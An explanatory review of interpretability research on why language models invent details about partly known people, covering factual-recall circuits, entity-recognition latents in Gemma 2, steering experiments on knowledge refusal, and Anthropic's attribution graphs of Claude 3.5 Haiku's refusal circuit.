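# Why language models invent details about people they only partly know

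## How a model recalls a fact about a person

Language models sometimes answer a question about a real person with a detail that is specific, plausible and false, such as a birthplace, an employer or the title of a paper the person never wrote. Researchers usually call this hallucination or confabulation. It is a particular problem with partly known people, whose names the model recognises but about whom the requested fact is missing or not retrieved. The leading explanation is that a familiar name makes the model less likely to respond that it doesn't know, even when it has not retrieved an answer. To test that explanation, researchers need an account of what happens inside a model when recall succeeds.

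In *AI hallucinations* (2025), the Austrian privacy group noyb describes its complaint against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answer to a Norwegian man who asked about himself. ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children, but falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of them. Euronews (2025) reported the same mixture of true and false details. Neither account examines the model's internals, so the case doesn't show what caused the error.

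### Four senses of knowing

Suppose a user asks a model which secondary school a reserve basketball player of the 1990s attended, and the model's training text mentions him a few hundred times, nearly always in match reports.

A model can "know" this player in four senses. It may recognise his name, meaning that the name triggers different internal activity than a made-up one would. It may associate the name with basketball, a team and a city. It may have the name of his school stored, so that at least one prompt would produce it. Or it may retrieve the school when asked this question in this wording.

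A model can recognise a name but connect it only with a sport, and it can store the name of a person's school but fail to produce it when asked. Experiments therefore need a rule for what counts as known, and it is usually a rough one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested players, films, cities and songs. They counted one as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They concede that a model might guess an attribute of something it does not know, or know the thing but miss the attributes they tested. The reserve player fits this scheme badly. If the model gets only his team right, he is excluded from the data, and if it gets his team and birthplace right, he counts as known even if it invents his school.

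### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name splits into the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The paper studies GPT-2 and GPT-J, which each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

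The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used, 28 in GPT-J). A layer does not replace the vector at a position but adds to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds in that layer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

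Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, then brings in transformed information from them according to those weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network inside the layer, processes each position separately. Many researchers think of it as a kind of look-up table, in which a pattern in the incoming vector triggers a stored addition to that vector.

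After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Under the backward-only rule, the last token of a name is the first position where the model can use the whole name, since "Jordan" could follow many first names besides "Michael". In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the vector at "Jordan" can't include information from the words after it, so whatever the model looks up at that point, it looks up without any information about which attribute it will need.

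A base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant, usually with examples of declining to answer. Ferrando and colleagues use "knowledge refusal" for cases where a model declines because it lacks information, rather than because the request is dangerous.

### Ways of looking inside

Some methods only read a model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on that activity to predict a property, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from a middle layer, applies the step the model normally uses to convert its final vector into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Both methods give correlational evidence. If a probe works, the information is in the vector, but the model may never use it.

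With other methods, researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output. Ablation removes a component, or sets its contribution to zero, to test what the model can no longer do without it. Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into a run on different input, to test how far the output shifts toward the first run's answer. Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the residual stream, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. Researchers can also remove a direction. These directions are often "features", which represent something a person can interpret, such as the familiarity of a name.

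An intervention can show that a component or direction affects the answer, which no probe can do. It does not show that the model has no other route to the same answer. Strong steering along a direction also does not show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, because the steering may produce vectors that normal text never would.

### Three steps from name to answer

A language model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in roughly three steps. Early layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan" at the "Jordan" token and add what the model has stored about him to the vector there. Attention in the middle layers then carries information from that vector to the last token, "of", where the model predicts the answer. By the upper layers, the sport outweighs his team, his birthplace and whatever else the vector contained. The last two steps overlap because the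 same attention heads tend to both carry the information and extract the sport from it.

The first evidence for this came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used activation patching on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), running the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, it correctly completed sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored a single vector to its clean value. Restoring a vector just before the answer helped, as expected. Restoring one in the middle layers at the last token of the name also helped, which was surprising,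 and at layer 15 this recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came through the MLPs. Restoring their contributions at this location recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what the vector at that position contains. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, they found tokens such as "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". They also took the top 50 tokens for each name and counted how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share was close to 50% in the later layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the raw token vectors in GPT-2. Cancelling the early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. The model therefore seems to gather many attributes at the end of a name, most of which aren't needed to answer the question.

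To trace how information reaches the last position, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to other parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence, which carries the relation (here "plays the sport of"), lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the effect occurring at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the person.

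When attention heads extract the answer from the name's vector, they select it from among many candidates. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, at least one attention update at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. But in the name's own vector at the moment of extraction, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average.

The Michael Jordan example and the most detailed findings come from *Fact Finding*, by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023). They studied 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football in Pythia 2.8B, an open base model with 32 layers. Counting from zero, attention layers 0 and 1 bring the parts of the name together, and MLPs 2 to 6 turn the combination into a vector from which a probe can read the sport. To tie this result to the model's own workings, they replaced the trained probe with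 the three directions that one attention head in layer 16 translates into the names of the sports. Using only these directions, they identified the right sport with 86% accuracy. They report that some of these heads extract an athlete's sport even when the sentence calls for a different fact, so an unrequested association can reach the place where the answer forms.

Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, for films, songs and cities as well as players. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but reports that in Qwen-type models, a family from Alibaba, factual associations are located more in attention than in the MLPs. Geva and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in GPT-2, where for 30.2% of the extraction events they found an attention head whose own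 weights link the subject to the attribute. Nanda and colleagues warn that their account extrapolates from athletes. They also failed at their main goal, to explain how the MLPs perform the look-up, and suggest treating those layers as a black box.

Editing experiments give another reason for caution about where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues supported their account by rewriting the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. But Bau Lab's *Factual Association* points out that later experiments changed facts by editing weights in locations other than the one patching had identified. Nanda later commented under *Fact Finding* that such edits insert a louder fact that drowns out the old one. The three steps hold up fairly well as a description of how information flows, but less well as an account of where the model stores each fact.

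### Where recall breaks down

Geva and colleagues looked only at questions that their models answered correctly. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers to find the step at which recall had failed. They used about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries on many kinds of subject, not only people, and three models with six to seven billion parameters each.

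Their test again used the logit lens, this time to check whether what the MLPs add at the last token of the name placed the true answer in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2). If the answer appeared there in no layer, they classed the error as a failure to build the representation, which they call a knowledge enrichment hallucination. If it appeared in at least one layer and the model still answered wrongly, they classed the error as a failure to extract the attribute.

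| Model | Queries answered correctly | Errors in building the representation | Errors in extracting the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Patching experiments by Yu and colleagues supported this division. They added noise to the name until the model happened to rank the true answer above the wrong one, then swapped single vectors between runs to see which ones contributed to the error. These vectors came mostly from lower MLPs at the name when the model had failed to build the representation, and they came from attention in the upper layers just before the answer when it had failed at extraction.

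The two kinds of error also differed in how strongly the name was associated with each answer. In extraction failures, the name was strongly associated with the wrong answer (1.69, on a measure that compares the input vectors of the two words) and less strongly with the right one (1.17). In building failures, both associations were weak, at 0.81 and 0.47. Noise left the false answer in place 86% of the time in building failures, compared with 45% in extraction failures. The paper contradicts itself on the model's uncertainty. The text describes the model as less certain in building failures, but the table gives those errors lower entropy, which means more certainty.

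The exact shares in the table deserve some scepticism. Yu and colleagues attribute GPT-J's many building failures to a lack of general knowledge, yet GPT-J answered slightly more of its queries correctly than Pythia did. The 1% threshold is also generous. A common answer such as "France" could reach the top 320 tokens for many names without the model having stored the fact, so some "extraction failures" may really be missing knowledge. Conversely, an attribute that never surfaces at the name may still be stored in the weights. Yu and colleagues note that the logit lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers. Still, the interventions agree with the readings, and it seems safe to say that models make both kinds of error.

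### Why a base model answers anyway

A base model gives an answer even when it hasn't learned the fact, because it is trained to predict how text continues. The words "Fact: he plays the sport of" are nearly always followed by a sport, so a model that predicted an admission of ignorance would usually be wrong.

The order of recall makes invented answers more likely. Information about the relation reaches the last position early and narrows the options to sports, whether or not the name later contributes anything. If the name contributes nothing, the most common sports are still the most likely tokens, and even a loose association, such as an American city, may be enough to favour baseball over cricket. The model also can't leave the output blank. Its probabilities over the vocabulary must add up to one, so some token always ranks highest, and an admission of ignorance is only one of the possible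 continuations. The experiment by Yu and colleagues rules out such an admission, because it scores only capitalised words as answers.

The base model still carries some trace of whether a name is familiar. Nanda and colleagues found that known names produce larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layers 1 and 2 of Pythia, well before the model has finished looking up the sport. Training on prediction alone gives the model little reason to connect that trace with saying "I don't know", but chat training can teach it to do so. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google's developers included examples in Gemma 2's fine-tuning that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination. The resulting chat model declines some questions about names it does not recognise, and Ferrando and colleagues searched the base model for features that such refusals might use.

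## Features in Gemma 2 that mark a name as known or unknown

A base model carries some trace of whether a name is familiar, but a chat model may not use that trace when it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues investigated this in November 2024 and later presented the work at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They searched the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for features that respond to known or unknown names. They then changed those features to see whether the chat models refused more or less often, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

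### Sorting names by what the model gets right

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. They turned each entry's attributes into unfinished sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", had the base model complete them, and checked the completions with a matching program that tolerates small differences in spelling. For players, the attributes were birthplace, birth date and teams.

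Under the labelling rule described earlier, the researchers discarded names with exactly one right answer, a group that contains many partly known people. They therefore compared names labelled known with names labelled unknown and left out most of those in between. This is a sensible way to find a feature, but it provides little evidence of how the feature behaves for partly known names.

They used half of the remaining names to find features, 10% to choose settings and 40% for testing.

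### Sparse autoencoders

A single vector in the residual stream can hold many features at once, and a model seems to represent more features than the vector has entries. Reading the entries one by one is therefore not much help. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

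Here $x$ is the model's vector, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_j$ is the direction for dictionary entry $j$, and $a_j$ is that entry's strength in $x$. Researchers call the entries latents. The dictionary has far more entries than $x$ has numbers, but for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero.

The network computes the strengths from the vector itself:

$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(x W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

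$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A latent "fires" when its strength is above zero. Training penalises both the gap between $x$ and its reconstruction and the number of latents that fire, which encourages the network to reconstruct $x$ from few latents. Training doesn't specify what each latent should respond to, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

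Ferrando and colleagues did not train their own autoencoders for Gemma 2. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the base models. In terms of the first equation, steering means turning latent $j$ up by an amount $\alpha$:

$$x^{\mathrm{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

### Separation scores

To find latents that respond to familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues recorded which ones fired at the last token of each name. They gave every latent a separation score:

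$$s_j^{\mathrm{known}} = f_j^{\mathrm{known}} - f_j^{\mathrm{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j^{\mathrm{known}}$ is the share of known names on which latent $j$ fires, and $f_j^{\mathrm{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names. A score of 1 means the latent fires on every known name and no unknown one. The score for unknown names is $f_j^{\mathrm{unknown}} - f_j^{\mathrm{known}}$.

They wanted latents that worked for all four types of entity, so they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the types. As an invented example, suppose the data contain 400 known and 600 unknown players. Latent A fires on 20 of the known players (5%) and 540 of the unknown ones (90%), so its unknown score for players is the difference, 0.85. Latent B fires on 40 of the known players (10%) and 360 of the unknown ones (60%), so its score is 0.50. The invented scores for the other types are as follows.

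| Invented latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The procedure picks B, although A is much better at spotting unknown people. It selects the most general latents, and a latent specialised in people could do better on people. Ferrando and colleagues also dropped any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, since it would not be specific to names.

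In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The lowest score across entity types rose in much the same way, so latents that respond regardless of entity type appear mainly in the middle of the model. The two top latents were a known-name latent in layer 13 and an unknown-name latent in layer 15.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked those two latents on 800 test entities from the original data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The known-name latent reached 0.874 and the unknown-name latent 0.745. Both carry information about familiarity, but the unknown-name latent is a fairly rough detector, even on data that left out the hard cases between known and unknown.

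### What the latents respond to

The known-name latent fires on "LeBron James" and "San Francisco", while the unknown-name latent fires on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player. A small change to a famous name is enough to make the unknown-name latent fire instead, as with "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested both latents on sentences about companies, landmarks and fantasy kingdoms, and concluded that they generalise well beyond the four original types.

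As a check that did not depend on their labels, they collected the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so the models should not know them.

| Share of new titles that set off | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-name latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-name latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of these titles activate neither latent, so an inactive unknown-name latent isn't evidence that a title is known to the model. New songs often reuse old titles, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of these titles may overlap with the training data, which could help explain the 22% in the 9B model.

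In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name and unknown-name latents barely track how predictable a token is. Predictability could have explained them, since "Men" is easy to guess after "12 Angry", while the last piece of an obscure surname is hard to guess. The researchers tested this by comparing each latent's strength with the probability the model had given to the token, across a large sample of web text. The correlations were 0.067 for the known-name latent and zero for the unknown-name latent, which they called negligible.

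The first of those figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the known-name latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens and a signal that rare can't correlate strongly with much. If it were simply on or off, and the tokens it fired on were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would still be only about 0.08. The zero for the unknown-name latent is better evidence, although the paper reports that this latent too tends to fire on tokens of somewhat lower probability. Comparing known and unknown names matched for predictability would have been a clearer test.

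### Steering the chat model

The autoencoders were trained on base models, so Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same directions also matter after chat training. They rephrased their sentences as questions ("Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?") for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. For each type of entity, they asked 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as a claim to have no access to real-time information. They added the latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that close the user's turn.

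Turning up the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost 100% of the questions in all four categories, including one about LeBron James's birthplace that it had answered before. Turning up the known-name latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly. In one example, the unsteered model declined to say when Wilson Brown was born, but after steering with the known-name latent, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

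They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model altogether. For every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that writes along the direction $d$ (a row vector of length one):

$$W^{\mathrm{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this edit, no layer could add anything along $d$, and refusals fell sharply. The first experiment shows only that the direction can cause refusals, but this one suggests that the chat model needs something along it to refuse as often as it does.

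The strength $\alpha$ was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vector being edited, so the added direction outweighs everything else at that position. Adding any direction at this strength might disrupt the model enough to make it decline to answer, so the researchers repeated the test with 10 random latents at the same layer and strength as a baseline.

Stronger steering does not make the model steadily more cautious. The appendix lists Gemma 2 2B's answers, at steering strengths from 0 to 1,200, to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know. Unsteered, it answered Berlin. At 100 it answered Germany, and from 200 to 400 it declined to answer. At 500, which is inside the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player. By 800 it was writing about a "Leo Barnhart", with stray characters in the text.

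The other models gave similar but weaker results. Llama 3.1 8B already refused so many questions about unknown names that refusals could hardly increase, so the researchers also tested it on known names. Steering with its unknown-name latent raised refusals and removing that latent's direction lowered them, but steering with the known-name latent did not lower them.

This asymmetry doesn't fit well with the leading explanation of invented details. If a familiar name suppresses refusal, the known-name latent should have the stronger effect. In these models, there is much better evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity promotes refusal. Both ideas could be true, since a familiar name could reduce refusal simply by not triggering the unfamiliarity signal, but the experiment doesn't show that recognizing a name actively suppresses refusal.

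### Whether the model uses the latents on its own

Steering at twice the length of the vector does not show what the latents do at the values they take in ordinary text. Che and Li investigated this question in their audit, using the same chat model and the same two latents.

Che and Li first repeated the original steering at a strength of 400. Without steering, the model abstained on only 33% of 400 questions about entities it did not know. With steering, it abstained on 79%. This is a large increase, but short of the near-total refusal in the original report. Che and Li also counted abstentions differently, using an OpenAI model with a written rubric, whose labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

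Next they set the unknown-name latent to the 95th percentile of its natural range, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting it at the same token to the much higher value that the published steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points. The gap between 12 and 46 points suggests that much of the original effect came from editing the tokens after the name, although the two tests used different questions.

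They also swapped latent values between matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown one. Across 148 pairs, the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entity, a net difference of 41 pairs. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question reproduced 12% of that difference, equivalent to five pairs, and copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. For the known-name latent, the same swaps reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are imprecise with so few pairs, but all four are far below 100%.

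A model answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's usual name than when it uses a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game Battlefield Play4Free. In a test of 500 pairs, the usual name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole vector at the end of the usual name into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name latent's value recovered none. Whatever helps the model find the answer is in that vector, but the known-name latent does not carry it.

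These results weaken the claim that the chat model relies on these particular latents, but they don't show that familiarity is irrelevant to refusal. Che and Li also computed a single direction in layer 15 by subtracting the average vector for known names from the average for unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, giving unknown names a known name's value along this direction removed 61% of the natural difference in abstention, while giving known names an unknown name's value produced only 27% of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7% and 89%. A broader familiarity direction therefore does affect abstention at ordinary values, though the effect varies between models, and the latent found by the autoencoder captures only a fragment of that direction.

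Ferrando and colleagues cut the unknown-name direction out of the weights, whereas Che and Li's swaps changed only one token in one layer. Other layers or positions could still carry the same information. Che and Li saw this with a direction for refusing instructions, where setting it to zero at one place lowered refusals by 5 points and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-name direction may also matter more across the whole model than at the end of a name.

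### More attention to familiar names

Recognition could affect the answer itself as well as the decision to give one. In the account of recall described earlier, attention heads in the middle and upper layers carry attributes from the end of the name to the position where the model predicts the answer. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B are L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3. Ferrando and colleagues found that for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promoted the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", while L20H3 promoted "NBA" and "basketball". For the German town of Detmold, L18H5 promoted "Westfalen" but also "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen", so it also extracts some loose associations.

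Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. A head sets the weight of an earlier position by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key, computed from the vector at the earlier one. Adding something to the vector at the end of a name can therefore change the key and therefore the weight. Turning up the unknown-name latent on a known name reduced attention to that name, and turning up the known-name latent on an unknown name increased it.

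For this experiment, the researchers used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength used in the refusal tests. They compared each latent with 10 random ones over 100 prompts and counted how often it changed average attention in the expected direction significantly more than the random ones did.

| Model | Known-name latent raises attention | Unknown-name latent lowers attention |
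|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the best-scoring unknown-name latent had almost no effect, but the second best passed in 9 of 10 comparisons. In these tests, unlike the refusal tests, the known-name latent had at least as much effect as the unknown-name latent in both Gemma models.

Ferrando and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that recognition regulates the extraction of attributes. It is good evidence that the directions can regulate it, but the vectors of known names also contain stored facts that the vectors of unknown names lack, and these facts could attract attention without the recognition latents. If recognition does increase attention by itself, then for a partly known person the heads would attend more strongly to a vector that lacks the requested fact, and would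 retrieve whatever else it contains.

The latents also had a small effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" on average, even without steering, in response to questions about unknown names such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no". Steering with the known-name latent made "yes" slightly more likely for these names, and steering with the unknown-name latent made "yes" less likely for known names.

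### A separate signal of uncertainty

A model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict errors. They left out refusals and sorted the chat model's remaining answers into right and wrong. They then examined the model's activity at a formatting token between the question and the answer, just before the answer's first word. For each latent and entity type, they calculated a score by dividing the difference between the latent's average strength on right and wrong answers by the standard error of that difference. They selected the latent whose lowest score across entity types was highest.

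The best latent separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100, meaning that it activated more strongly on a random wrong answer than on a random right one about 73% of the time. In ordinary web text, the same latent activates on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". It also raises the scores of words connected with not knowing.

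This latent differs from the recognition latents mainly in its position. Because the model cannot use later words when it processes a name, a recognition latent at "Brown" must take the same value in "Wilson Brown was born in" and "Wilson Brown attended", even if the model has stored one fact and lacks the other. A latent at the end of the question can reflect which fact the user wants. In a chat question, words such as "Where" may come before the name and hint at that fact, but Ferrando and colleagues did not select the recognition latents for sensitivity to such hints.

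The uncertainty result is seriously limited for this topic because it doesn't cover people. The researchers used Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model than Gemma 2 2B. It refused nearly all the questions about players, so they left players out and based the score on films, cities and songs. They saw a similar separation in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An AUROC of 73 is also too low to filter answers reliably, since many wrong answers would look as safe as right ones. Still, the result suggests that the model's internal activity already indicates uncertainty when it gives some false answers, and that chat training has not fully connected this signal to refusal.

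### Partly known people

The study makes a reasonable case that a model's complete unfamiliarity with a name can be detected inside the model, and that amplifying this signal can make a chat model refuse to answer. It does not show that models avoid inventing details about unfamiliar people. Gemma 2 2B gave Leo Barnhorst a birthplace without any steering, and Che and Li's 33% baseline suggests that such answers are common in this model. If the model also invents details about people it doesn't know, familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

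Partly known people require a different comparison. Researchers could take the discarded players, those with one right answer, and check how often each recognition latent fires on them. They could then ask the chat model for the attributes it had got wrong and see whether it refuses less often than it does for players it knows nothing about. If the leading explanation is right, it should refuse less often, and changing the familiarity signal within its ordinary range should shrink the difference. Ferrando and colleagues report neither test. Their known group also mixes people whose attributes the model has fully learned with people for whom it has learned only two, and the separation score does not distinguish between them.

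The study's closest case to a partly known person is Wilson Brown, after steering made the name register as familiar without adding any facts about him. The model then gave a false birth date, as the leading explanation predicts. But this is a single example at an extreme steering strength, and the same intervention barely lowered the refusal rate across the 100 questions. A circuit that researchers at Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence that a familiar name suppresses refusal.

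## How a familiar name suppresses refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, declines to say which sport someone called Michael Batkin plays. But when a user asks it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it names one he didn't write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the computation behind both answers. They argue that a tendency to decline is active by default in every chat, and that features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress it. They suggest that Karpathy's familiar name suppressed refusal even though the model didn't know the answer.

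The study adds to the work on Gemma 2 by tracing the connections between features and including a fabrication that happened without steering.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered the activity of which others as a model processed one prompt and produced one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

The original MLPs are hard to trace through because each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features, but its features predict the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

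They then run the prompt, record how strongly each attention head attended to each position, and hold those weights fixed. This makes the effect of one feature on another a simple multiplication, and the total input to a feature is a sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$ on this prompt, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. Feature $t$ fires only if $h_t$ passes a threshold. If $w_{s \to t}$ is negative, $s$ inhibits $t$. The graph also contains "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, which nobody can interpret. The researchers remove the less influential nodes and group features with related meanings by hand. They give each group a label, such as "can't answer", based on the texts that make its features fire.

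Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked 1945. Steering Gemma 2 with its recognition latents changed how strongly some heads attended to a name, but the graphs can't show whether recognition has a similar effect in Haiku.

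Anthropic later developed a way to fill this gap. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. For the World War II question, they found that certain heads attend to the option where "correct answer" features are active. The same analysis could test whether "known entity" features draw attention to a person's name.

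Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so if a model invents an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features, the graph of that answer won't show them. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the team found these features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people and looking for features that were active on at least one prompt of a pair.

The transcoder is also an imperfect copy of the model. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best transcoder chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest prompts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the pressure to use few features makes these transcoders miss features in the middle layers, where Gemma 2's most general recognition latents appeared. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses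 and test them by changing features in the original model.

### Michael Batkin and refusal by default

Without chat formatting, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of that apology and found two competing routes. On one, features related to sports activate features that promote the names of sports. The other outweighs it and leads to "I apologize". This second route centres on the "can't answer" group, which fires when the assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond.

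These features receive input directly from features that fire on chat-formatted prompts in general, so any chat seems to push the model somewhat towards refusal. A group of "unknown name" features adds to this push. They receive input from the pieces of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to activate for any name unless something inhibits them.

"Default" here refers to a standing input that other features can outweigh, so it does not mean that Haiku refuses most questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the broader claim that refusal is the model's default behaviour for any given question. The connection from chat features supports this, but the study demonstrates it on only a few questions about people.

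Other chat models don't all behave this way. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested name recognition in a panel of models and found that some refused often, while others always wrote a confident biography. Refusal can also depend on something other than the name. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. The model refused 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events mention a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. This model seems to answer by default, and a recent date seems to trigger refusal.

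### Michael Jordan and the features that inhibit refusal

When the question is about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues found that every "can't answer" feature from the Batkin prompt was inactive or weaker on the Jordan prompt. Features related to Jordan activate two groups of features, which the researchers call "known answer" and "known entity", and both groups inhibit the "can't answer" features.

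The content of the answer comes through a partly separate route from the decision to answer. Jordan's features promote "basketball", and the word "sport" promotes sports in general. A model could therefore decide to answer without having the right answer.

To test the inhibition, the researchers turned up the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt. Haiku stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Anthropic reports that turning down the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also made Haiku answer quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

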